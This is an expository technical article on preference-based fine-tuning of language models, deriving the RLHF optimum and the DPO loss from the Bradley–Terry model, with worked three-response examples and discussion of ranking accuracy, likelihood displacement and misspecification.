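# Preference-based fine-tuning as statistical estimation: what each framework can guarantee

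## How is preference-based fine-tuning a problem of statistical estimation?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text and has usually been trained on written examples of good answers. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many such choices shifts the model towards the kind of response that people pick. Most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and comparisons also capture qualities such as tone or politeness, for which no single correct answer exists.

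Two families of methods use these records. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which took shape between 2017 and 2022, first fits a model that scores responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, with no separate scoring model. Many variants of DPO followed. All of these methods face the same statistical difficulty, which is that the data record only which responses won and which lost. From these results, they must estimate something unobserved, such as a score for each response or the language model that would do best by those scores.

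### One pair, and a model of how people choose

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) translates the field's vocabulary for statisticians. A prompt is a covariate, and a response is a draw from a conditional distribution. That distribution is the language model, usually called the policy and written π. A recorded preference is a noisy outcome that reflects a hidden utility.

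Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on responses from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which gives one preference pair, made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

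To get from such pairs to an estimate, one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of the literature starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 to measure playing strength and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every response a hidden number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

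The link function σ turns a reward difference into a probability. Here σ is the logistic function, so the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's.

Suppose the South Africa question has only three possible answers. Response A names Zuma, B names Ramaphosa, and C names Ramaphosa and advises the user to check. Let their rewards be 0, 1 and 2 (illustrative numbers, like the others attached to these responses below). Then people prefer B to A about 73% of the time, C to B also about 73%, and C to A about 88%. A still beats C in roughly one comparison out of eight, so a single record can favor the response with the lower reward even when the model holds exactly.

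Fitting the rewards is ordinary maximum likelihood. Given $n$ recorded pairs, one looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If 73 people out of 100 choose B over A, this loss is lowest when B's reward exceeds A's by about 1. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a linear function of features of the prompt and response, fitting it is a logistic regression on feature differences.

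The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards within a prompt. Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons could reveal the shift. In statistical terms, the level of the reward is not identifiable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards imply identical preference probabilities. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine whether a good answer about South Africa deserves more reward than a good answer about cooking. The scale of the reward is identifiable, because doubling all three rewards would raise B's chance against A from 73% to 88%, which would not fit the data.

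Two further conditions concern the data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewards are comparable only among responses connected by a chain of comparisons. If annotators compare A with B but never compare C with either, C's reward could be anything. A real reward model is one neural network shared across all prompts and responses, so it will still produce a number for C, but that number comes from how the network generalises rather than from any comparison with C. The paper also cites Ford's 1957 result that a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, some member of each group beats some member of the other. If C wins all its comparisons, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward goes to infinity. This can easily happen in small datasets, even when people's true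 preferences are quite mild.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF has two stages. The first fits a reward model with the likelihood above. The second trains the policy to score well on that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

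The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The number β > 0 sets how strongly the penalty applies, so a larger β means smaller changes to the policy. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a policy that produces very different responses can get high scores for bad text. The usual algorithm for this second stage was proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that takes small, bounded steps. Ziegler and colleagues used it for text generation in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

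Suppose the reference policy answers A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2, and set β = 1. Keeping this policy gives an average reward of 0.7 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2, but the divergence penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 reduces the total to 0.39. At this β, always choosing the best response is therefore worse than keeping the reference policy. The optimum lies between the two, and a short calculation gives it exactly.

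Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation for one line, and write both parts of the objective as sums over responses. The objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] \;=\; -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not equal 1. Call its sum $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divide by it. This defines a proper distribution,

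$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π = π\*. So π\* is the optimum: the reference policy, with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

This step relies on the first assumption of the DPO derivation, that **the policy is unrestricted** and can match π\* whatever its shape. Rafailov and colleagues state their result for "a general non-parametric policy class", but neural networks with a fixed number of parameters form a parametric class.

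For the three responses the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 | |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32. The difference is 1.03, which equals log Z, as the formula requires. The policy still gives the wrong answer 18% of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces this to about 4%.

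### From the optimum to the DPO loss

In a real model the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible string of text, and nobody can compute it. DPO rests on the observation that, for learning from pairs, nobody has to. Take the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

This step also assumes that **the reference policy gives every response positive probability**. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives a response zero probability, the penalty for producing it is infinite, so the optimal policy also gives it zero probability, however high its reward. The log-ratio is then undefined, and the reward can't be recovered from it. Language models normally satisfy this assumption in theory, because their output layer gives every token a positive probability, but a response's probability can still be so small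 that it would never appear in practice.

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and comparisons cannot detect it. In the last column of the table, the log-ratios −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 are each lower than the corresponding rewards 0, 1 and 2 by log Z ≈ 1.03. But B's log-ratio still exceeds A's by 1, and C's exceeds B's by 1, which are the original reward differences.

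The last assumption is that **people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model** with the reward $r$. For any policy π, write $h_{\pi}(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$, which is β times the log-ratio. Then put the difference of two such terms in the place of the reward difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(h_{\pi^*}(x,y_1) - h_{\pi^*}(x,y_2)\big).$$

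The reward has disappeared from the formula. What remains is a probability model for the comparisons whose only unknown is the policy, and one can fit it by maximum likelihood like any other. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of π\*. Each recorded pair then contributes

$$-\log\sigma\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big),$$

and the average of these contributions over the data is the DPO loss.

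The quantity $h_{\pi_\theta}$ is the implicit reward. DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model in which this quantity stands where RLHF has a separate reward network.

A policy can be recovered from data that do not fully determine the reward because probabilities must sum to 1. Adding any nonzero constant to all three log-ratios in the table gives implied probabilities that no longer sum to 1, so exactly one of the equivalent rewards corresponds to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that equivalent rewards share the same optimal policy, so finding that policy does not require knowing the level of the reward.

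Training normally starts at $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where the predicted probability for every pair is one half and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At the true optimum, the average loss on comparisons of C with A is still 0.37 because people sometimes choose A. If a fitted policy's loss on these comparisons is well below 0.37, it has started to fit noise in the data.

### Terms for judging an estimator

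The *target of estimation* is the quantity a method would find with unlimited data if its assumptions held. For a reward model, this is the true reward, up to an added constant for each prompt. For DPO, it is π\*, here 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The DPO target depends on the reference policy and the developer's choice of β as well as on people's preferences. With β = 2, the same preferences give a target of about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35.

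*Realizability* is the assumption that the set of models under search contains the target. For example, a policy whose only adjustable setting is the probability of C, with A and B always in their original ratio of 5 to 3, cannot reach π\*, where B is more likely than A. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) state the assumption separately for the reward models that RLHF searches and for the policies. They also note that it often fails in practice, for instance when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

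*Misspecification* means that no model in the set matches how the data arose. The policy may be too limited, as in the example just given, or people's choices may fit no reward, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that maximum likelihood for a misspecified Bradley–Terry model still converges to the member of the model family closest to the true preference probabilities in average KL divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it is compared in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons were collected.

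An estimator has *consistency* if its estimates converge to the target as the data grow. This is a minimum requirement, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough. That depends on the *convergence rate*, which is how fast the error shrinks as data are added. In classical problems with a fixed number of parameters, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 100 comparisons of B with A give an estimate of their reward difference with a standard error of about 0.23, and 400 comparisons reduce it to 0.11. For C against A, 100 comparisons leave a standard error of 0.31, because nearly predictable outcomes carry less information about the size of a difference. Fang and colleagues warn that the classical theory does not carry over directly when the number of unknowns grows along with the data. A language model that keeps receiving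 new prompts is closer to that situation than to the classical one.

*Coverage* describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a good policy, or every candidate policy, would give. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) measures the demanding version with the ratio

$$C^{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

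where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses and Π is the set of candidate policies. If the data come from the reference policy in the example and Π contains every distribution, the ratio is 5, which the policy that always answers C attains. For π\* alone it is only 1.75. Now add a nonsensical fourth response that appears once in a million samples. The ratio for π\* barely changes, but $C^{\text{all}}$ jumps to a million, since some candidate policy always gives the nonsensical answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates the same contrast with a choice among slot-machine arms. Picking the arm with the best estimate is safe only if the data include enough pulls of every arm. Ranking arms by a cautious lower bound is safe with good data on the arm one hopes to match.

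### Three kinds of guarantee

A theorem about a preference-based method may concern the optimum with unlimited data, the error from a finite sample, or the policy at which training stops. Papers describe all three as showing that a method "works", and readers can easily mistake one for another.

Guarantees about the optimum describe where the loss has its minimum, assuming infinite data and perfect minimisation. Shi and colleagues prove that when the true reward and the optimal policy both lie in their model classes, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal value, although their paths through training differ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, over a finite set of responses, DPO with unlimited data has exactly one solution if the reference policy and the distribution that supplies the pairs both give every response positive probability. A unique solution can still be a bad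 one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO fails with a restricted policy, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation.

Finite-sample guarantees bound the distance between the estimate from $n$ comparisons and that ideal solution. The bound depends on the convergence rate and on coverage. A valid bound can still be useless if the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt{n}$ is a coverage ratio in the millions.

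Guarantees about training concern the numbers in the model when somebody ends the run. The theory of the optimum says that a smaller β always allows a larger departure from the reference policy. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds that the departure actually achieved first rises with β and then falls, and explains this with a simple model. Let Δ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is β/2 at the start. Suppose that updates become negligible once this size falls below some tolerance $t$, which stands in for noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. If β is at most $2t$, the policy never leaves its starting point. Above that threshold, Δ stops at

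$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{t}-1\Big),$$

which is largest near β = 4.6$t$. With a tolerance of 0.01, Δ ends at about 23 for β = 0.03, 28 for β = 0.046 and 4.6 for β = 1. The model is crude, since it follows a single pair with a fixed winner and ignores how pairs interact. Even so, it shows how a correct theorem about the optimum can mispredict which of two training runs will move the policy further.

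Some papers separate these errors. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a constrained variant of DPO with three error terms. The first is the gap between the target and the best policy in the class, the second is sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the number of comparisons $N$, and the third is the distance between that best policy and the one training returned. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the first term into error from a network that is too small, which a larger network removes, and error from preferences that no reward can represent, which stays the same at any network size.

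### DPO-type methods in 2026

DPO remains in regular use, though less often at the frontier. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, lists several models from the second half of 2025 that used it. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used it on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning, Nvidia combined it with a second offline objective for Nemotron 3, and Liquid AI ran a length-normalised version for LFM2 before a final round of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better ones. He also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

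## Does DPO make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones?

DPO does not always make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Minimising the DPO loss improves the preferred response's odds against the rejected one, compared with the odds under the reference policy. Those odds can improve while the preferred response remains the less likely of the two.

This section distinguishes four properties. A *relative gain* means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than under the reference policy. *Correct ranking* means that the preferred response is now more likely than the rejected one. *Rising probability* means that the preferred response is more likely than it was before training. *Better generations* means that people prefer the trained policy's own output to the reference policy's.

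Some of these already differ in the South Africa example. People prefer B to A, and under the optimal policy B goes from 0.6 times as likely as A to 1.6 times as likely, so B gains on A and overtakes it. But B's probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292 because C gains so much. This fall isn't a failure, since the average reward nearly doubles.

The DPO loss on a pair depends on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses only through their ratio. If training cut both probabilities to a tenth of their current values, the loss would not change. The loss therefore directly controls only one of these properties, relative gain.

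### What a low loss secures

Wills and colleagues measure relative gain with *contextual preference accuracy*. Take two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt, let η be the probability that people prefer $y$, and let $g = h_\pi(x,y) - h_\pi(x,y')$ be the difference in implicit reward. This difference is positive exactly when $y$ has gained on $y'$ relative to the reference policy. The accuracy is

$$P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\,\mathbf{1}\{g>0\} + (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{1}\{g<0\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{g=0\}\big],$$

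which is the share of human choices that agree with the direction in which training moved the pair, with half credit where nothing moved. Because people are inconsistent, even the best possible value $P^*$ is below 1. If the three pairs in the South Africa example come up equally often, $P^*$ is 0.78.

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the expected DPO loss and $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the lowest value that any predictor of people's choices could reach. The difference is the excess logistic risk, and it limits the shortfall in accuracy:

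$$P^* - P(\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(\pi)-\mathcal{L}^*}.$$

The proof is short, and Wills and colleagues present it as a standard result about logistic loss. For one pair, let $q=\sigma(g)$ be the predicted probability. The excess loss equals the KL divergence between a coin with heads probability $\eta$ and one with heads probability $q$. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|\eta-q|$ by the square root of half that divergence, and the accuracy lost on the pair is at most $2|\eta-q|$. Averaging over pairs preserves the bound.

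An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows accuracy to fall 0.2 below the best possible, and a gap of about that size can occur. Suppose people prefer one response 60% of the time in every pair, and the policy predicts just under 50%. The excess loss is then 0.0201, and the accuracy is 0.4 where 0.6 was possible. Training has to come very close to the minimum loss before the bound guarantees much. That minimum depends on how consistent people are, which can't be determined from a dataset with one label per pair.

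A policy can reach the maximum score, $P^*$, by moving every pair only slightly in the right direction. The reference policy scores exactly 0.5, however well or badly it ranks responses. The bound therefore guarantees only gains for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. As Wills and colleagues note, the preferred response may still be less likely than the rejected one, both responses may have lost probability, and the policy's output may be no better.

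### A pair that stays in the wrong order

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.60. The preferred response's reward is higher by 1, so people choose it 73% of the time. With β = 0.5, the formula for π\* multiplies the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by $e^{1/0.5}\approx 7.4$, so the odds against it fall from 60 to 1 to about 8 to 1. The exact RLHF optimum therefore still produces the rejected response about eight times as often as the preferred one. The preferred response becomes more likely only if β is below about 0.24, because 1/β must exceed log 60 ≈ 4.1.

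The preferred response's probability can rise or fall, depending on the rewards of the responses outside the comparison, which hold the remaining 0.39 of the probability. If they all have the same reward as the rejected response, the preferred response's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.07. If their reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, it falls to about 0.003. The DPO loss on the pair is the same in both cases.

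Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule. Let $O_\pi$ be the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ under a policy π, which is the first response's probability divided by the second's. If a proportion α of people prefer $y_w$, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then DPO and RLHF share an optimum with

$$O_{\pi^*} = O_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

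A bad enough starting ratio outweighs the preference term, so even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order.

### Does a bad reference policy separate DPO from RLHF?

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from such cases. Their condition on the reference policy is that its odds for every pair in the data satisfy

$$\log O_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

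In the case above, the left side is −4.1 and the right side is −2, so the condition fails. The condition correctly identifies the pairs that the RLHF optimum ranks in the order people prefer. Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds. Where it fails, they argue, RLHF produces a policy that favours the rejected response, while DPO keeps raising the preferred one relative to the reference.

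I don't think the "only if" survives a reading of its proof.

 The argument, in an appendix, starts from the RLHF optimum, shifts a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts the pair only with the preferred response as the winner. If people choose at Bradley–Terry rates, 27% of the records of this pair have the labels the other way round, and those records pull in the opposite direction. With $m$ for the difference in implicit reward and $p=\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, the expected loss is

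$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The expected loss has slope $\sigma(m)-p$, which is zero only when $m$ equals the true reward gap of 1. The policy at that point is the RLHF optimum, with the same 8-to-1 odds. Raising $m$ to 1.2 lowers the loss on the correctly labelled records from 0.313 to 0.263 but raises the expected loss over all records from 0.582 to 0.586. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and an unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, whichever response it favours.

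The paper itself contains signs of the problem. The step that lowers the loss never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so the same step would also "prove" that the methods differ on pairs where the condition holds. The proof of the "if" direction avoids this only by assuming Bradley–Terry labels. The appendix also opens with the concession that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the same stopping point through an analysis of training. A DPO step pushes a response up when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the current policy, so the push ends when the two are equal.

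A related difference comes from finite data. Most datasets have one judgment per pair, so the preferred response has won its only comparison and nothing stops $m$ at 1. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a unanimous preference with a pair that only one person has labelled. This overfitting affects pairs whether or not they meet the condition, and a reward model fitted to the same labels would overfit too.

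The condition is still a useful diagnostic for the target that both methods share. Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-odds have a standard deviation of 46.69. Response length probably explains much of that spread, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability. The rewards also look too small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap of 0.02 would mean that people choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The scores are therefore probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the true violation rate may be lower.

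### Changing the target: Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours higher log-odds for preferred responses, with weight γ. The resulting loss is DPO's with a margin subtracted:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)-\gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

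They prove that a large enough γ makes the optimum rank every pair correctly. For the pair with probabilities 0.01 and 0.60, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.0103. The formula again leaves out records with reversed labels, although the loss subtracts the margin from those too. Including them raises the threshold to about 0.0144. A large enough γ still works, but it must be larger than the theorem states.

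A stricter version, Conservative Explicitly Constrained Preference Optimization, requires the preferred response to lead by a set minimum in every pair. The exact margin depends on the unknown reward gap, so Yang and colleagues assume the worst case, a gap of zero, which removes the need for a reward model. By their formula, with a minimum close to zero, the margin roughly cancels the 60-to-1 odds in the example and leaves the preferred response ahead by about 7 to 1. They have not tested this version.

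They did test the main method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, it won 26.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, and DPO won 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the figures were 32.6% and 28.9%. The gap was much wider when they deliberately spoiled the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the data:

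| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with a newer judge, so they are not comparable with the 26.6% and 25.1% above.

As a control, Yang and colleagues also ran DPO with the reference policy's log-odds set to zero wherever they were negative. Both this version and Constrained Preference Optimization give correct ranking at the optimum, but their win rates were 23.9% and 34.0%, respectively. Correct ranking at the optimum therefore can't account for the whole gain, and Yang and colleagues credit the way the margin adapts to each pair.

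### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

Chen and colleagues measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets. On validation data from AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% after normalising for length. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 40% and 53%, so low ranking accuracy also occurs in models trained without DPO.

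A model that exactly optimized the DPO objective would rank far more pairs correctly than the trained models do. For Zephyr, its median accuracy over a range of β would be 99%, measured by total probability. This ideal is probably too generous, because it treats the observed share of raters who prefer a response as the true probability and unanimous pairs as almost certain. Still, the trained models fall well short of it, and training runs show why. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked incorrectly had switched order by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mostly because the model widened the gap between responses in pairs it already ranked correctly.

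They also derive how low the loss on a pair must fall before the policy ranks it correctly. If $c$ is the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected response, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For the 60-to-1 pair, this threshold is 0.12. The loss starts at 0.69, and at the true optimum it is still 0.31 on a correctly labelled record, so a policy that matches people's choices never reaches the threshold.

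Yang and colleagues later tracked pairs in which the preferred response had gained on the rejected one, relative to the reference model, but was still less likely. Under DPO, many of these pairs stopped improving just before the two responses became equally likely. The gradient weakens as the preferred response gains, and for the 60-to-1 pair it would have less than a quarter of its initial strength by the time the odds were even.

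Ranking responses more accurately doesn't reliably make a model generate better ones either. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with GPT-4-judged win rate during DPO training. Both rose while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that increasing the margin between preferred and rejected responses too much damages the model's ability to write, which it acquired mainly in pretraining.

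### When preferred responses lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* for cases where the average log-probability of preferred responses falls during training even as the loss falls. Other researchers had attributed this to limited model capacity, long responses or interactions between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

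They explain this by how a language model scores words. It multiplies a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for each candidate word. A DPO step moves the hidden vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words share, presumably including their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference. The step therefore raises the score of any word whose vector points along what remains, and that word can be "Yes".

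Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to an equally good answer. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss. Pairs of similar responses are common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) points out that UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, pairs different models' answers to the same prompt, and it finds displacement on test data as well as in training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so the lost probability has few good answers to move to.

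In the South Africa example, at least, reaching the optimum doesn't require preferred responses to lose probability on average. If one draws pairs of different answers from the reference policy, the winners' average log-ratio at the optimum is +0.23. Some researchers have argued that a fall is inevitable, as *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts. Their argument assumes that preferred responses are distributed like samples from the reference policy, which makes their average log-ratio minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. The average over such samples is −0.33 at the optimum in this example, but winners are not typical samples.

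Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a different account in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes departures from the reference policy only on responses that appear in the data. When a response's probability changes by a factor $t$, its contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e\approx 0.37$. Responses outside the data incur no penalty, so if one of them has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimum of this second objective reduces every recorded response to 37% of its reference probability or less. Preventing this drop requires a penalty function with its minimum at $t=1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues use $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets this condition, though they have not proved that the condition is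 sufficient.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with each penalty to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs, or passes through the data. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under the new penalty. DPO's win rate against the reference policy fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while the new method's stayed near 51%. The two methods were about level after one epoch, so the new penalty improved the win rate only when training continued past the first epoch.

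Other remedies act on the preferred response directly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes Bounded-DPO, which guarantees a lower bound on the preferred response's probability, though the analysis covers only one pair per prompt. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines a length-normalised DPO loss with a supervised term that rewards the preferred response. The usual decline in that response's probability largely disappears, but the study did not run the same training without the term. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) still finds that under plain DPO both responses lose probability in Pythia-410M, while the separation between them improves.

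## What does DPO learn when the language model cannot represent the true reward?

If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, data is unlimited and the policy is unrestricted, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. A real policy has a fixed number of parameters, and changing one of them changes the probabilities of many responses. When such a policy cannot represent the true reward, DPO learns the representable reward that best predicts the recorded comparisons. That reward depends on which pairs people compared, and the resulting policy can be worse than the reference policy.

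### A projection weighted by the data

Each setting of a policy's parameters gives an implicit reward, and these rewards form a set $\mathcal{R}$. If there are a million prompt-response pairs and the policy has a thousand parameters, $\mathcal{R}$ is at most a thousand-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space, so most rewards are not in $\mathcal{R}$.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, describes what DPO does with a true reward $r^*$ that lies off the surface. Let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times people compared $y$ with $y'$, and let $p_r$ be the choice probability that a reward $r$ implies under the Bradley–Terry model. The minimiser of the DPO loss has the implicit reward

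$$h_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_{h}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface of rewards implied by the policies the language model can represent. This follows from applying the general result about misspecified Bradley–Terry fits to those implied rewards.

If the true reward lies on the surface of rewards the policy can represent, up to a constant for each prompt, the policy can make every term zero, and the number of comparisons for each pair doesn't matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better usually means fitting another worse, and DPO gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

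### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give a minimal example of this failure. One prompt has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely and gives a mean reward of 1.

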